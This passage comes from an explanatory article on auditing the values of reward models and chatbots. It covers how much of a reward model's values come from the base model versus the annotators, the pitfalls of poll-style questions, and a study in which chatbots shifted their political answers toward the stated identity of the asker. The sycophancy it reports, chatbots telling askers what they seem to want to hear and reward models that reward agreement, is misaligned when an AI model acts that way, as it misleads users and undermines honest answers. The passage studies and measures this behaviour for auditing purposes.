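Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. At first, the two models' scores moved closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families" and "marriages". The preference data clearly had an effect, but how much it could change the scores depended on the amount of data, the starting model and probably the training method.

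| Models compared | Preference data | What happened to the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 comparisons from one source | It narrowed, then levelled off about a third of the way through training |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source | It shrank as the data increased, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it |
| Qwen (a model from Alibaba) with Llama or Gemma | About 100,000 comparisons | It did not close |
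| Llama and Gemma, trained by other researchers | More than 630,000 comparisons | A large difference remained |

The last result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons are too few, because those researchers used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved more of the model's values too. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so training the whole model might also have given a different result. The 100,000 comparisons are fewer than the 162,000 that Anthropic had in 2022, so large developers may collect enough to remove this particular difference, though other differences may need more.

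The experiments tested very short answers to an unusual question. Few annotators have had to decide whether love is greater than freedom, so their labels gave the reward model little to learn from. We expect the starting model to matter most in such cases, and less on subjects that the annotators judged thousands of times. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but a normal chatbot reply is much longer.

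Even so, a reward model's values may differ from its annotators' values. If a company finds that its Gemma-based reward model ranks relationships highest, it can't conclude that its annotators did, because the same labels might have produced a Llama-based model that ranked freedom highest. The choice of starting model can also affect a chatbot in two ways. The usual penalty in RLHF keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from, and if the reward model comes from the same family, its scores may favor the same values.

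### Separating the annotators' share

To find out how much of a reward model's values come from the data, an auditor has to change one thing at a time. She can train the same starting model on different data, then train different starting models on the same data. Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same pairs of answers, and she trains two starting models separately on each group's judgments, producing four reward models. The table shows invented counts of communion words among each reward model's 100 highest-scoring words.

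| Starting model | Trained on group 1's labels | Trained on group 2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 40 | 30 |
| Gemma | 60 | 50 |

Changing the annotators makes a difference of 10 words, and changing the starting model makes a difference of 20. An auditor who had only the Llama-based model trained on group 1's labels and the Gemma-based model trained on group 2's would see a difference of 10 words in the wrong direction. She would think group 2 cared more about relationships, when its labels favoured them less.

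The effects of the base model and the annotators might not simply add together. If the Llama-based models had both scored 40, the annotators would have made a difference only with Gemma, and no single figure could describe their share of the influence. The auditor should also train each combination several times, because random choices in training can produce differences too.

Both groups need to judge the same answers. Christian and colleagues found that switching between their two sources of preference data made little difference, but those sources didn't overlap, so they differed in questions and answers as well as labels. Ali and colleagues came closer to the ideal comparison, though they measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than general outlook.

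This test requires the original data and enough computing power to train several models. Outsiders who have only a finished reward model can describe which values it favors and compare it with its starting model, if they know which it was, but they can't work out what the annotators contributed.

### Do poll questions measure a stable opinion?

As we have seen, people often have no opinion on a question before a pollster asks it, even though polling assumes that they do. There is at least as much reason to doubt that AI systems have one. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that most studies of models' values use questions with a fixed set of answers. A chatbot that would normally explain both sides of an issue may pick one if it has to choose between "approve" and "disapprove".

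Fixed options cause a similar problem with reward models. If "Approve" scores higher than "Disapprove", a balanced paragraph might still score higher than both. But this is easier to fix, because the auditor can add the paragraph to the list and have the model score it. Refusals and unreadable answers are mainly a problem with chatbots, since a reward model scores any text, including nonsense.

The wording of a question affects both language models and reward models. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which language models' apparent political leanings varied with the topic, the wording and the context. Elle tested reward models on many formats of one poll question and found that the order of the answers' scores changed little. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found much larger effects. In one of their tasks, a reward model had to score a morally acceptable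 action above an unacceptable one. One leading model was right 39% of the time with the researchers' standard wording, worse than guessing, and 99.6% of the time with a prompt that made the instruction explicit. An auditor who had used only the standard wording might have concluded that the model favored unacceptable actions.

Another difficulty is that a general tendency to agree can look like a political leaning when an audit uses agree-or-disagree statements. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 such statements. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) classifies 36 of them as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and the rest as neither. If agreeing with a right-wing statement scores one point to the right and agreeing with a left-wing one scores one point to the left, someone who agreed with everything would average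 (36 − 20)/62, or about 0.26 points to the right. A reward model that gave higher scores to agreement in general would seem right-wing for the same reason.

### Who does the chatbot think is asking?

Törnberg and Schimmel are mainly concerned that chatbots adapt to the person asking. They put 1,643 political questions from three sources to six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left when they had no information about the asker. The researchers had answers from each party's supporters for 1,540 Pew questions, and on these the chatbots' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time.

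The researchers then took the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties and added a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Description of the asker | Questions on which the chatbots were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figures above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
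| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

Describing the asker as a conservative Republican lowered the figure by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the chatbot. Describing the asker as a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect, partly because there was less room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the chatbots already respond as if the asker wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the chatbots to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test on 30 questions, they asked the chatbots which answer the asker wanted to hear. The chatbots named the Democrats' favoured answer 75% of the time when given no description of the asker, 87% when told the asker was a progressive Democrat, and 19% when told the asker was a conservative Republican.

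These replies are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers acknowledge that a chatbot's account of what the asker wants may not reflect what produced its answer. A chatbot that leans left might also tend to say that other people want left-wing answers. And when the researchers described the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers to those 30 questions moved to the right by less than a tenth as much as they did for a conservative Republican. If the chatbots usually leaned left mainly because they assumed an academic was asking, we would expect a larger shift.

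Another objection is that the chatbots read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel think some instruction-following was probably involved, but they reply that the chatbots furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, whereas chatbots with firm left-wing views should have resisted. However, there were only six chatbots, and one that starts further left has to move further to reach the same position.

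The experiment shows that a single figure for a chatbot's politics is misleading. A conservative who mentions her views may get different answers from the ones an auditor recorded. The left-wing lean still appeared whenever the asker didn't mention their politics, so the experiment doesn't show that the lean is an illusion.

It is less clear whether reward models have the same problem. Elle added descriptions of a person to the poll questions, for example by telling the model to answer as if it were in a certain age group. The effects were small, and the scores usually matched the group better without the description. But Ghate and colleagues' more recent models were better at picking a user's preferred answer when they had a description of the user. A reward model doesn't write answers, but it can give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, and a chatbot trained on those scores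 would learn to flatter. An auditor can test for this by changing only what the user says about her politics and checking whether the scores for the same answers change.
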